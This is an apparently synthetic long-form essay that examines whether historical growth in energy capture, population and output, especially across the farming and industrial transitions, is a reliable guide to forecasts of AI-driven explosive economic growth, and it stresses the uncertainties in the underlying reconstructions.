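# Past growth in energy capture and output as a guide to AI-driven growth

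## The question and the terms it needs

The world economy grows by about 3% a year, and has grown at roughly that rate for as long as most people alive can remember. Over longer periods the rate has changed a great deal. It rose after people took up farming, roughly ten thousand years ago, and again after the Industrial Revolution, the shift to coal, steam and factories that began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century. Some forecasters think artificial intelligence could raise it again, perhaps tenfold, when machines can do most of the work and research that people do now. Trammell and Korinek (2023) argue in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that growth sped up with the onset of industry, and that there is no reason to insist that it cannot speed up again.

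Doubters also cite history. Several economists who gave their views for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* objected that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. That is true, but 3% growth would have looked just as unprecedented in 1700. The two camps' forecasts are far apart. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to American output over ten years with the view that world output could grow by more than 30% in a single year.

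### Output, people and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year. According to a 2025 feature in *The Economist*, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish*, GWP grew by an average of 0.1% a year over the seventeen centuries before 1700 and 0.5% a year from 1700 to 1820; annual growth reached 1.9% by the end of the nineteenth century and averaged 2.8% in the twentieth.

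Growth rates this small are easier to picture as doubling times. Output that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. For slow growth, this is approximately 70 divided by the percentage growth rate.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Total growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 700 years | 1% |
| 0.5% | 139 years | 5% |
| 3% | 23 years | 34% |
| 30% | 2.6 years | nearly 14-fold |

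The growth rate in the top row is imprecise. Any rate between 0.05% and 0.15% rounds to 0.1%, and those two rates give doubling times of about 1,400 and 460 years. A small error in an ancient growth rate therefore greatly changes claims about how many times faster a later period grew.

The bottom row marks the usual threshold for "explosive growth". *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses that term for GWP growth above 30% a year. In the Asterisk debate *The Great Inflection?*, one participant calculated that even at 20% a year, ten years of growth would equal about 90 years at 2%, the rate at which output per person grew over the twentieth century.

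Total output is output per person multiplied by the number of people, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of their growth rates. If output per person grows by 2% and population by 1%, total output grows by 1.02 × 1.01 − 1, or 3.02%. The same is true of energy. If a society's population doubles while its energy use per person stays the same, its total energy use doubles.

The split matters because there is a limit to how fast human populations can grow. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility. A population that doubles in ten years grows by about 7% a year. Even at that rate, an economy growing at 30% a year would need output per person to rise by more than 20% a year.

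### Where the gains went before industry

For most of history growth had the opposite make-up. In a Malthusian economy, named after the English writer Thomas Malthus, extra output mostly becomes extra people and leaves income per person near its old level. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany between 1730 and 1870, gives the standard equations. Without their random shocks, they are:

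- wage: w = α − βp
- birth rate: b = c₁ + γw
- death rate: d = c₂ − δw

Here w is the logarithm of the real wage, p is the logarithm of population, α is the level of technology, and the other letters are constants. Population growth lowers the wage because more people share the same land. A higher wage leads to more births and fewer deaths.

Suppose somebody invents a better plough. Technology α goes up, and so does the wage. Births then exceed deaths, the population grows, and the wage falls until births and deaths balance again. Setting b equal to d gives the wage at which that happens: w = (c₂ − c₁) / (γ + δ). Technology does not appear in it at all. The plough has left behind more people, each living about as well as before. (If inventions keep coming at a steady pace, the wage settles a little above this level, but it still does not keep rising.)

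Scholars disagree about how well this describes real societies. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory*, from a Cambridge book on economic prehistory, concludes that the gains from new techniques went almost entirely into population growth. In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, the historian Ian Morris (2022) thinks many scholars have pushed the idea too far. He points out that Malthus was writing about food and distinguished it sharply from manufactured goods. Morris accepts that diets and health were typically no better in 1500 CE than in 4000 BCE. But he concludes from excavated houses that people had far more goods, by his estimate roughly three times as much.

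The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because tripling over 5,500 years is growth of only about 0.02% a year. This growth left people with better houses, but it was too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Any acceleration before 1800 would therefore show up mostly in total output or total energy, rather than in living standards.

### How the comparison reached AI forecasting

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* whether an economy that had sped up several times might do so again. Holden Karnofsky (2016), of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), defined "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

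He reasoned that both revolutions seem to have come largely from new technologies and ideas, which people developed using their intelligence. Two such events had happened in about 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300, so he thought it a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented. Because "comparable" leaves so much to judgment, he added more concrete tests. An AI system would pass one of them if it could do the jobs that pay more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at about the cost of human workers.

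That still left open how big a change the Industrial Revolution had been. In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, tried to measure it, in a study that grew out of his work for Open Philanthropy and that he published as a personal project. He wanted measures of human well-being and power that reached back to about 1000 BCE, and settled on six:

- life expectancy at birth
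- output per person
- the share of people in extreme poverty
- energy capture per person
- war-making capacity, as a stand-in for technology
- the share of people living in a democracy

All six measures begin to improve sharply shortly after 1800. Output per person, in 1990 international dollars, stays between about 90 and 200 from ancient times to 1800, then reaches 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000. Average life expectancy may have shifted by about five years over the whole pre-industrial period, and its peak after industrialisation was about 36 years above its peak before. Wars, plagues and the fall of empires hardly show on the charts. Muehlhauser concluded that no other transition in recorded history comes close in size. The shift to farming might come close, but he had too little data on human well-being in that period to say much about it.

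The evidence for the rise after 1800 is solid, but the flat trend before it is less certain because some of it comes from assumptions. Muehlhauser had no measured world series for early life expectancy or poverty, so he drew gently rising lines to match what historians believe. For output he used estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. According to Hanson, who also used these estimates, DeLong inferred early output per person from how fast the population was growing. Using those figures to show that early incomes stood still is therefore partly circular. Muehlhauser also assumed that the Industrial Revolution produced the later gains, but called that assumption "quite plausibly wrong" and hard to prove.

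Readers kept underestimating the scale of change Open Philanthropy meant. In a 2019 note, *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller, and reprinted his six charts to show the difference. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) still found it unclear what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean in practice. They proposed keeping "radically transformative" for change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and using "transformative" for technologies like electricity, which altered most of life without changing the long-run measures as much. They also noted that no single technology clearly caused either revolution on its own, which complicates the parallel with AI. Clusters of technologies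 seem to have caused them, perhaps together with other social changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone answer that AI may itself be a method for producing a cluster of technologies.

### Why count energy as well as output

Energy capture is all the energy that people take from their surroundings, as food, animal feed, fuel and raw materials. Researchers usually give it in kilocalories per person per day. Modern energy statistics mostly cover primary energy, a narrower category that counts energy as first extracted or harvested, before conversion losses. These statistics leave out food, so the two series need adjusting before they are combined.

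Energy is a useful measure mainly because it is physical. To compare the output of a Roman town with that of a modern one, an economist has to decide what a tunic is worth in dollars, and what a telephone would have been worth to someone who could not have bought one at any price. A kilocalorie is the same quantity in both towns, and societies without money or markets also used energy. Morris estimated energy capture over sixteen thousand years from archaeology, written records and observations of living societies, without using prices. His figures are rough, but they do not depend on DeLong's rule for turning population into income, so they provide a partly separate check on the output series.

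No economy can run without energy. A person needs roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day to stay alive, and every good or service takes some energy to make or deliver. Muehlhauser quotes the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, who calls energy "the only universal currency" because people must convert some form of it to get anything done. This makes energy a useful test of growth forecasts. If somebody predicts that output will double every few years, it is fair to ask where the energy would come from.

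But energy capture measures only part of what people gain from energy. Morris separates the amount of energy people capture from how efficiently they use it and the range of things they can do with it. If an engineer redesigns a steam engine to do the same work on half the coal, output stays the same and energy capture falls, though people are better off. The measure also leaves out the quality of energy. A kilocalorie of firewood counts the same as a kilocalorie of electricity, though only the electricity can run a computer. So output can grow faster than energy capture for quite a while, and a slow rise in energy capture does not by itself prove that the economy is stagnating.

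### Choosing the past cases

Anyone forecasting from past cases has to decide which cases count. Forecasters call the chosen set a reference class. Forecasting from a reference class goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people planning a venture tend to be too optimistic because they neglect how similar ventures turned out. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes the remedy, the "outside view", which is to find a set of similar past projects and base the forecast on the spread of their results.

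*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) adds that the set has to include failures as well as successes, and that in rare cases the outside view will miss an extreme outcome because nothing like it has happened before.

Someone forecasting the cost of a railway can look up many other railways, but someone forecasting the effect of AI on growth has only two big accelerations to look at, farming and industry. Both were picked because they succeeded, so a fair comparison also needs the times when growth picked up and then faded, as in Rome and in Song China. Even then, the forecast depends heavily on which cases are included. The richest economies since 1870 have grown by about 2% per person a year, decade after decade, which suggests more of the same, while the record of the past ten thousand years shows growth speeding up. AI Impacts found it unclear which of these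 should count for more. David Roodman, who has modelled long-run growth, warned in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* against taking the label "outside view" too seriously, since it can be applied to several models that disagree with one another.

### Three questions to keep apart

A past acceleration might be evidence about whether a step change is possible, how large it could be, or how quickly it could arrive. A case can be strong evidence about one of these and nearly worthless for another.

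A step change is a lasting move from one typical growth rate to a much higher one. Planned Obsolescence's *Could AI accelerate economic growth?* explains that economists are often sceptical about AI because new technologies typically raise output once, after which growth returns to its normal rate. An economy growing at 2% that adopts a technology worth an extra 20% of output, spread over ten years, will grow at nearly 4% for that decade and then return to 2%. In the fifth year, an observer could not tell this boom from a step change. Growth stayed higher after farming and industry, which shows that step changes can happen. Whether AI could cause one depends on whether it would work in the same way.

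The size of a past rise in growth depends heavily on which dates one compares, so two forecasters can both predict another industrial revolution and mean very different increases. On *The Economist*'s figures, growth was five times as fast from 1700 to 1820 as in the centuries before 1700, and twenty-eight times as fast in the twentieth century. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) divides the same history into separate industrial revolutions and finds that the second and third each roughly doubled the growth rate, from 0.54% to 1.20% and then to 2.50%. Its scenario of an AI "industrial revolution" involves an increase of similar size. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra, by contrast, used "transformative AI" to mean AI that raises world growth to 20–30% a year, about ten times the present rate.

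Growth rates also take time to change. Muehlhauser dates Britain's Industrial Revolution to roughly 1760–1830, but places the bend in many of the world measures between about 1800 and 1880. Growth in world output took about two centuries to rise from its level before 1700 to its twentieth-century average. In the figures Davidson used, growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and then only a few hundred to reach 3%. Doubling times don't measure how long such a change takes, because they describe an economy that is already growing at the new rate. At 30% a year, output doubles in 2.6 years, but the rise from 3% to 30% could still take a decade or a century.

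## Sixteen thousand years of estimates, and how they were made

Nobody measured energy use or national income in the ancient world, so the early growth rates all come from modern reconstructions. Asterisk's *GDP* dates the first systematic estimates of national wealth or income to the seventeenth century at the earliest. The AI debate relies mostly on two reconstructions, Morris's estimates of energy capture and DeLong's of world output, and both involve a good deal of guesswork.

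### From Cook's diagram to Morris's series

Earl Cook, a geoscientist at Texas A&M University, published a diagram of energy use through history in Scientific American (1971). It has only six points, the earliest of which is about 2,000 kilocalories per person per day for *Homo habilis*, an early relative of modern humans. The diagram shows 12,000 for the first farmers, 26,000 for the farmers of north-west Europe around 1400, 77,000 for western Europeans in 1860, and 230,000 for North Americans around 1970. Cook gave no sources, which Morris calls infuriating.

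Morris (2010) used these figures as starting points anyway. In *Social Development*, a technical appendix to his book *Why the West Rules—For Now*, he treated Cook's number for each way of life as the normal level, then looked for evidence that a particular society stood above or below it. He began with the best-documented period, working back from 2000 to 1700, then moved to ancient Greece and Rome, then to the end of the last ice age, and filled the gaps last. Most of this work went into his 2013 book *The Measure of Civilization*.

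Morris estimates that people in 14,000 BCE used 4,000 kilocalories each per day, made up of the 2,000 they needed as food and another 2,000 for fuel, clothing, tools and shelter. He argues that the remains archaeologists have found are too rich for a much lower figure and too poor for a much higher one. He considers this figure sounder than any other before the eighteenth century.

For farming societies, most of the total is plant matter that people don't eat, especially firewood. Here Morris relied on Smil, who found that tropical hunter-gatherers often burned less than 500 kilograms each per year, farmers in colder climates as much as 2.5 tonnes, and north-west Europeans and North Americans in the eighteenth century between 3 and 6 tonnes. By Morris's conversion, 2.5 tonnes a year ranges from 12,000 kilocalories a day for green wood and grass to 22,000 for dry wood and straw, so the estimate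 can nearly double depending on how dry the fuel is.

He also checked his estimates against houses and wages, and these checks do use prices. An average house in classical Greece cost 1,500 to 3,000 drachmas, when half a drachma bought 5,000 kilocalories of food. The house was therefore worth 15 to 30 million kilocalories, or about 1,400 to 2,700 a day if it lasted thirty years. This measure is loose because it counts the food the money would have bought, which need not match the energy the builders used. The figure is also for a whole house, so divided among five people it comes to a few hundred kilocalories each per day.

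Estimates based on wages are much higher. The historian Walter Scheidel calculated that shortly before 400 BCE an Athenian man's daily pay bought wheat containing more than 22,400 kilocalories, and by the 320s at least 33,500. Morris was wary of these numbers because they mostly reflect state pay, and most people probably worked on family farms or in family firms. He settled on 20,000 to 25,000 kilocalories for Greece in the fourth century BCE.

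For the long stretches without texts, Morris compared excavated sites. At Abu Hureyra in Syria, people lived in flimsy huts around 12,000 BCE. By 4500 BCE, a family at Tell Madhhur in Iraq had a mudbrick house of 170 square metres. The later family clearly captured more energy, but nobody can work out from a floor plan how many kilocalories more. So Morris chose numbers that were plausible alongside the neighbouring estimates. He rejected Cook's estimate of 12,000 for the farmers of 5000 BCE for this reason. If energy capture had already been that high and then grown as the later archaeology suggests, it would have reached about 30,000 by the end of the Bronze Age, around 1200 BCE, almost the same as at the height of the Roman Empire. Morris found that very improbable and chose 8,000.

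That is reasonable when evidence is thin, but it means the early estimates are not independent. An error at one date will tend to shift the estimates for nearby dates in the same direction.

Morris made one series for the "West", meaning the societies that grew out of the first farming region in south-west Asia, and another for the "East", those that grew out of the first farming region in China.

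| Year | West (kcal per person per day) | East (kcal per person per day) |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 BCE | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 5000 BCE | 8,000 | 6,500 |
| 1 CE | 31,000 | 27,000 |
| 700 | 25,000 | 27,000 |
| 1000 | 26,000 | 29,500 |
| 1700 | 32,000 | 33,000 |
| 1800 | 38,000 | 36,000 |
| 1900 | 92,000 | 49,000 |
| 2000 | 230,000 | 104,000 |

### The growth rates

The average growth rate between two of these figures is the natural logarithm of their ratio divided by the number of years between them. From 5000 BCE to 1 CE, for example, the West's rate is ln(31,000 / 8,000) / 5,000, or about 0.027% a year.

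| Period | West, per year | East, per year | Time for the West to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.009% | 0.010% | 7,400 years |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.027% | 0.028% | 2,600 years |
| 1–1700 | 0.002% | 0.012% | 37,000 years |
| 1700–1800 | 0.17% | 0.09% | 400 years |
| 1800–1900 | 0.88% | 0.31% | 78 years |
| 1900–2000 | 0.92% | 0.75% | 76 years |

In the West, the growth rate of energy capture per person tripled after 5000 BCE, fell almost to zero for seventeen centuries, and then rose about fivefold between the eighteenth century and the nineteenth. It was barely higher in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, and even that average is misleading. Cook's estimate for about 1970 and Morris's for 2000 are both 230,000 kilocalories per person per day. If both are right, energy capture per person in the leading region grew by about 1.3% a year from 1900 to about 1970 and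 then didn't grow for the rest of the century.

The East's rates before 1 CE only weakly confirm the West's, because the same historian produced both series by the same reasoning.

### How wrong the figures could be

Morris thinks his estimates are probably within 10% of the truth and definitely within 20%. He tested this on his index of social development, which includes energy, by raising all the Western scores, lowering all the Eastern ones, and considering whether the result was believable. Changing the scores by 20% puts Rome in 1 CE almost level with industrial Japan in 1900, which he says cannot be true.

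This is a fair test of whether East or West was ahead, which was Morris's question. Growth rates are a different matter. If every figure is 20% too low, the growth rates don't change at all. They change a lot if the figure at the start of a period is too high and the one at the end too low, or the reverse, and the damage is worst where growth was slow:

- **10,000–5000 BCE:** errors of 20% would allow anything from 0.001% to 0.018% a year.
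- **1700–1800:** errors of only 10% would allow anything from a slight decline to 0.37% a year.
- **1800–1900:** errors of 20% would still leave growth between 0.48% and 1.29% a year.

So small errors in two of the estimates could explain the apparent eighteenth-century rise, but not the nineteenth-century one. Morris calls his figure for 1700 "necessarily a guess", but argues for a range of 30,000 to 35,000 kilocalories. If people captured more than that, there would be little room for the growth of industry and transport by 1800, and if they captured less, the vigorous trade and farming of the previous three centuries would be hard to explain.

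Of the 92,000 kilocalories in 1900, Morris attributes 41,000 to fossil fuels, 8,000 to food and animal feed, and 43,000 to other plant matter. The last figure, up from 25,000 in 1800, is less certain than the others because official statistics generally leave out much of the plant matter that peasant households used. If it had stayed at 25,000, the total for 1900 would be 74,000 and growth over the century would be 0.67% a year instead of 0.88%. Even the lower rate is about four times the eighteenth-century rate.

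The early estimates are also widely spaced, so they can show that growth changed but give almost no information about how quickly. Morris gives one figure per thousand years before 4000 BCE, and one every few centuries from then until 1500 BCE. He points out that where archaeologists can date sites precisely, as they can from tree rings in the timbers of central European lake villages, an apparently smooth trend regularly turns out to be a series of short booms and collapses.

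### Following the leading region

For the "West" in these tables, Morris measured whichever part was most developed at the time. Until about 1400 CE this core was the eastern Mediterranean and its hinterland, except for five centuries when it also included Italy, under the Roman Empire. It then moved through northern Italy, Spain and France to north-west Europe. By 1900 it lay on both sides of the Atlantic, and the figure for 2000 is for the United States alone. The East's core also moved, from China's Yangzi delta in 1800 to Japan in 1900 and 2000.

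Morris did this because he wanted to know why the West came to dominate, and averaging industrial England with Russia's serfs would not have helped. In a review posted by IROWS, a research institute at the University of California, Riverside, the sociologist Christopher Chase-Dunn describes the result as data on the "leading edge" of development, and finds the account Morris builds on it rather too centred on the core.

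For studying the world economy, the choice matters most in the modern estimates. According to the summary of Cook's article in Scientific American, the United States had 6% of the world's people and used 35% of its energy, so the average American used more than eight times as much as the average person elsewhere. Shell (2016) gives about 300 gigajoules per person per year for the United States and 80 for the world, or nearly 200,000 and about 52,000 kilocalories a day.

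The Western series rises sixfold between 1800 and 2000. If the world average had also risen sixfold, to 52,000, it would have been about 9,000 in 1800, close to Morris's estimate for the leading farmers of 5000 BCE. That is implausibly low, given that the Yangzi delta was at 36,000. So the average person's energy capture must have grown much more slowly than the Western series.

Moving the core also hides some setbacks. Around 3100 BCE the city of Uruk burned and the large zone of Mesopotamian culture around it broke up. The Western figures keep rising because Egypt had become a new core by 3000 BCE. The series is a decent guide to how fast the most advanced society of each age could develop, but forecasts of gross world product cover all societies.

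Outside checks on Morris are scarce. One comes from Smil's *Energy and Civilization*, as summarised by the blog Strata of the World (2018). Medieval London used about 1,750 kilograms of wood per person per year, which is 14,000 to 17,000 kilocalories a day if the wood was dry. This is consistent with the roughly 21,000, including food, that Morris suggests for England early in the second millennium. The agreement is limited evidence, however, because Morris's own fuel ranges come from Smil. The two also disagree sharply about Rome. Smil's figure is at most a quarter of Morris's 31,000, low enough to erase all the growth since 5000 BCE.

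### The population figures

Estimating total energy or total output requires an estimate of population. Most of the AI literature uses the economist Michael Kremer's figures. His *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 5 million in 5000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE, 610 million in 1700, 900 million in 1800 and 1,625 million in 1900.

Kremer took most of these numbers from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. He used an older study by Edward Deevey for the earliest dates and United Nations figures for recent ones. The atlas's figures for most countries before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones also often inferred a population from their impression of the local economy, so using their figures to estimate the economy is partly circular.

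DeLong (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present*, remarked that almost all the long-run population estimates he could find were close together, and added that this does not make them correct. The exception he found was an estimate for 5000 BCE about eight times as high as the others. That would mean 40 million people instead of 5 million, and it changes the early history completely:

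| World population growth per year | With 5 million in 5000 BCE | With 40 million in 5000 BCE |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.004% | 0.046% |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.071% | 0.029% |

If 5 million people were alive in 5000 BCE, population growth sped up about sixteenfold after that date, but if 40 million were, it slowed down. With the higher estimate and the West's growth in energy per person, total energy grew by about 0.056% a year both before and after 5000 BCE, so it did not accelerate. The higher estimate may well be wrong, but the case for an early acceleration depends on rejecting it.

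Kremer knew the early figures were poor. He argued that the errors in the growth rates are proportionally large but tiny in absolute terms, because growth was so slow. He also got similar results from three other sets of population estimates. This is a decent defence of his claim that population growth has generally been faster when there were more people. It doesn't help someone work out how many times faster one ancient period grew than another, because that depends on the proportional errors. Kremer also considered whether the atlas had his theory built into it. He thought not, because McEvedy and Jones seemed to picture population rising after a great invention and then levelling off.

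Other well-known series also trace back to McEvedy and Jones's atlas, so their agreement about antiquity is partly due to shared data. The economist Charles Jones reused Kremer's populations in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), according to the paper's data file. Angus Maddison, whose historical national accounts are the main alternative to DeLong's, drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards and extends them backwards with Maddison's growth rates.

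### How DeLong turned people into output

DeLong needed estimates of output per person before 1820, when Maddison's world estimates began. He noticed that between 1820 and the Second World War, population grew faster when average income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more yearly output per person, in 1990 international dollars. He assumed that this relationship had always held and used it to estimate earlier incomes from population growth. When population hardly grew, the method gives about $340 per person.

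In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present*, reprinted by Equitable Growth in 2014, DeLong cheerfully writes that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air", but his reasoning is better than that suggests. People with plenty of land and food can double their numbers every generation, as European settlers in the Americas did, which is growth of about 2.5% a year. Between 5000 BCE and 1345 CE, the world's population grew by only 0.07% a year. DeLong concludes that poverty held it down. Skeletal evidence supports this, since men in pre-industrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 both today and before farming.

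This is good evidence that people were poor, but much weaker evidence of how poor they were in any given century. DeLong's figure for 1300 is $331, slightly less than for one million BCE. It is low because population did not grow in the century before and fell with the Black Death in the century after. Yet Morris reports that the wages of unskilled workers in Europe surged after 1350, because the survivors had more land each. Height also mostly reflects food and disease, while Morris found the growth mainly in fuel, houses and goods, which DeLong's method cannot detect.

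DeLong also adjusted his estimates for new kinds of goods. He estimated that about three-quarters of modern spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied growth in output per person since then by four, a step he called somewhat arbitrary. Output per person rises 34-fold between 1800 and 2000 in his preferred series, which includes this adjustment, and about eightfold without it. He published both versions, and the steep output curve in Muehlhauser's charts comes from the preferred one.

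Forecasters then used these numbers. In an essay for Coefficient Giving, Roodman credits Hanson as the first to study output instead of population over such a long period, mainly using DeLong's data. AI Impacts also used the data, calling the estimates plausible but saying it had not analysed them in depth.

### How big the step was

Estimates of how much faster the world grew in the nineteenth century than in the five thousand years before 1 CE vary enormously with the measure of growth.

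| Measure | 5000 BCE–1 CE, per year | 1800–1900, per year | How many times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population (Kremer) | 0.071% | 0.59% | 8 |
| Energy per person (Morris, West) | 0.027% | 0.88% | 33 |
| Total energy (the two rows above added) | 0.098% | 1.5% | 15 |
| Output per person (DeLong, preferred) | 0.001% | 1.25% | about 1,100 |
| Total output (DeLong, preferred) | 0.072% | 1.84% | 26 |

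The figure of 1,100 means very little because it comes from dividing by a number that DeLong's method makes almost zero. Total energy and total output are safer measures. Ancient growth was largely population growth, so these totals at least start from a growth rate clearly above zero.

The total-energy row is flawed because it applies the West's growth in energy per person to the whole world's population. If we use the East's growth instead, total energy growth speeds up about ninefold, which is probably closer to the truth for the world. Removing DeLong's adjustment for new goods lowers the figure for total output from 26 to 16. A forecaster could therefore use these data to defend any estimate of the industrial step from about 9 to about 26, even before considering AI.

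## The move to farming

About twelve thousand years ago, the climate of south-west Asia abruptly became warmer and wetter, and hunter-gatherers there began to plant wild wheat and barley. By 3000 BCE the region had domesticated crops and herds, permanent villages, ploughs, draft animals and the first governments. Farming clearly changed how people lived, but whether it sped up growth, and by how much, is much less certain.

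The move to farming was gradual. *Tendencies in the Tempo of Prehistoric Agricultural Expansions* (Fort, 2025) reports that people in the Zagros mountains of western Iran cultivated wild barley, wheat, lentils and peas for more than 2,000 years before domesticated wheat appeared there around 7800 BCE. They began managing goats sometime between about 9700 and 8200 BCE, and did not have domesticated sheep until after 7000 BCE. Ploughing began in the Middle East around 6000 BCE.

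### More food from each hectare

Most of these changes let a piece of land feed more people. Cultivation replaced plants people couldn't eat with plants they could. Herds turned grass into meat and milk. Stored food fed a village through the months when the land yielded nothing, so the leanest season no longer limited its population. Settled mothers didn't have to carry small children from camp to camp, so they could have the next baby sooner.

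The plough is a partial exception, because it raises output per worker as well as per field. A family with an ox can till more ground than a family with hoes. The ox's feed also counts as energy capture, so draft animals raise energy per person even if nobody eats any better. Morris thinks energy capture grew faster once ploughing began, and faster again after the first governments appeared around 3000 BCE. But his estimates for these millennia are too far apart in time, and depend too much on one another, to show that the plough was responsible. Any extra food also allowed families to raise more children, who then had to share the land.

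Did farming reward people better for an hour's work? The economist Samuel Bowles, in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive* (2011), estimated the food energy people got per hour, counting every kind of work involved:

c* = K f c μ / [H (p + s(1 + δd))]

Here a farmer harvests K kilograms in H hours of field work, f is the edible share of the harvest, and c is the energy in a kilogram. Each hour in the field requires p hours of husking and grinding, and s scales up the field work to make up for grain kept as seed or lost in storage. The remaining terms lower the result to account for risk (μ) and the wait between sowing and eating (δd).

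Bowles found that cereals returned an average of 1,041 kilocalories per hour of work and foraging 1,662, before adjusting for risk and delay. After those adjustments, farming returned 58% as much as foraging. A farmer who lives on two crops faces more risk than a forager who lives on nine species, and Bowles valued that risk at 8% of the farmer's yield and 2% of the forager's. He had to use data on recent peoples, which probably overstates farming's return relative to foraging's. Recent farmers have metal tools and far better crops than the first farmers had, while most surviving foragers live on poor land.

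Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues (2021) got the opposite result in *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies*. They compared 14 foraging societies with 22 that farm by hand, and found that the farmers produced 2,162 kilocalories an hour and the foragers only 729, while working similar hours. The results probably differ partly because the two studies counted different things. Kraft and colleagues included time spent eating, making tools and fetching water and firewood, which lowers the foragers' figure, while Bowles looked only at cereals, which need a lot of grinding. Both samples are small, and neither includes anyone farming half-wild grain with stone tools, so the first farmers could have produced much less per hour than foragers, or much more.

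Bowles sees little question that cultivation raised output per hectare, and he explains the spread of farming without assuming that it made work easier. A forager who plants a small plot gives up only the least rewarding part of foraging, so a little farming can be worthwhile even if farming as a whole is not. A few groups in unusual places might then have come to depend on it. They had more children, because settled life made children easier to raise, and they had reason to arm themselves to defend their stored food. In time they crowded out their neighbours. If Bowles is right, the extra output should show up as a larger population.

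### More births, and probably more deaths

The demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel compared about 200 cemeteries across the Northern Hemisphere and found a fairly abrupt rise in births after people took up farming. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports his estimate that births in the Levant, the eastern shore of the Mediterranean, rose from 4.5 per woman to 10.

He inferred this from the number of skeletons aged 5 to 19 as a share of all those aged 5 or over. Where women have more children, a larger share of the people who die are young. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) repeated the exercise with 101 European cemeteries. The median share was 16% before farming began and 27% afterwards.

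This is decent evidence that births rose, but the death rate can't be worked out from skeletons, so they can't show how fast a population grew. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly calculated in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (2015) that, with the survival rates of modern foragers, a population grows by 0.04% a year at 4.11 births per woman and by 0.08% at 4.15. One extra birth among 25 women is therefore enough to double the growth rate. With the same survival rates, ten births per woman would multiply the population by nearly two and a half every generation, which no region could have sustained for long. If births did double, deaths must have risen almost as much.

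### Counting radiocarbon dates

Researchers therefore turned to radiocarbon dates, a cruder but much more plentiful record. A larger population leaves behind more charcoal and bone for archaeologists to date. Each date is a range of possible years, with a probability for each year, and researchers add up these probabilities across thousands of samples. They treat the height of the resulting curve as a measure of relative population.

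Zahid and colleagues used 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado to estimate that the forager population there grew by 0.041% a year between about 11,000 and 4000 BCE, a rate that doubles a population every 1,700 years. Earlier studies of the same kind had found similar rates in Australia, North America as a whole, and Europe, where people were farming or starting to farm. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming had not raised the long-run growth rate, and that something that affected the whole species, perhaps climate or biology, had kept it near 0.04%.

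Downey and colleagues used 8,023 dates from 24 European regions and lined the regions up by the year farming arrived in each. They found that population boomed for 420 years, then fell by about a fifth over the next 840. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes a similar pattern in the central Mediterranean, where population rose from about 6150 BCE, peaked around 5550 and then fell until about 4500.

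| Population | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers in Wyoming and Colorado | 7,000 years | 0.041% |
| Foragers in Europe | before farming arrived | 0.012% |
| Farmers in Europe, boom | first 420 years | 0.172% |
| Farmers in Europe, decline | next 840 years | −0.024% |
| Farmers in Europe, boom and decline together | 1,260 years | about 0.04% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A population that grows 0.172% a year for 420 years doubles. If it then loses a fifth, it ends up about 1.65 times its original size. Over 1,260 years, that averages 0.04% a year, the same as for the American foragers. Foragers had booms too, so the farmers' boom should not be compared with the foragers' long-run average. Zahid and colleagues found that over single centuries, forager populations in Wyoming and Colorado rose and fell more than ten times as fast as the long-run rate.

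The method has weaknesses, and one could hide an effect of farming. Zahid and colleagues gave every date equal weight, whether it came from a camp or a village. Downey and colleagues estimate that a farming settlement held between two and eight times as many people as a foraging one. If the number of people per settlement grew fourfold over a thousand years, a count of dates would miss growth of 0.14% a year, more than three times the long-run rate being measured. If the same increase took five thousand years, the count would still miss growth of 0.03% a year.

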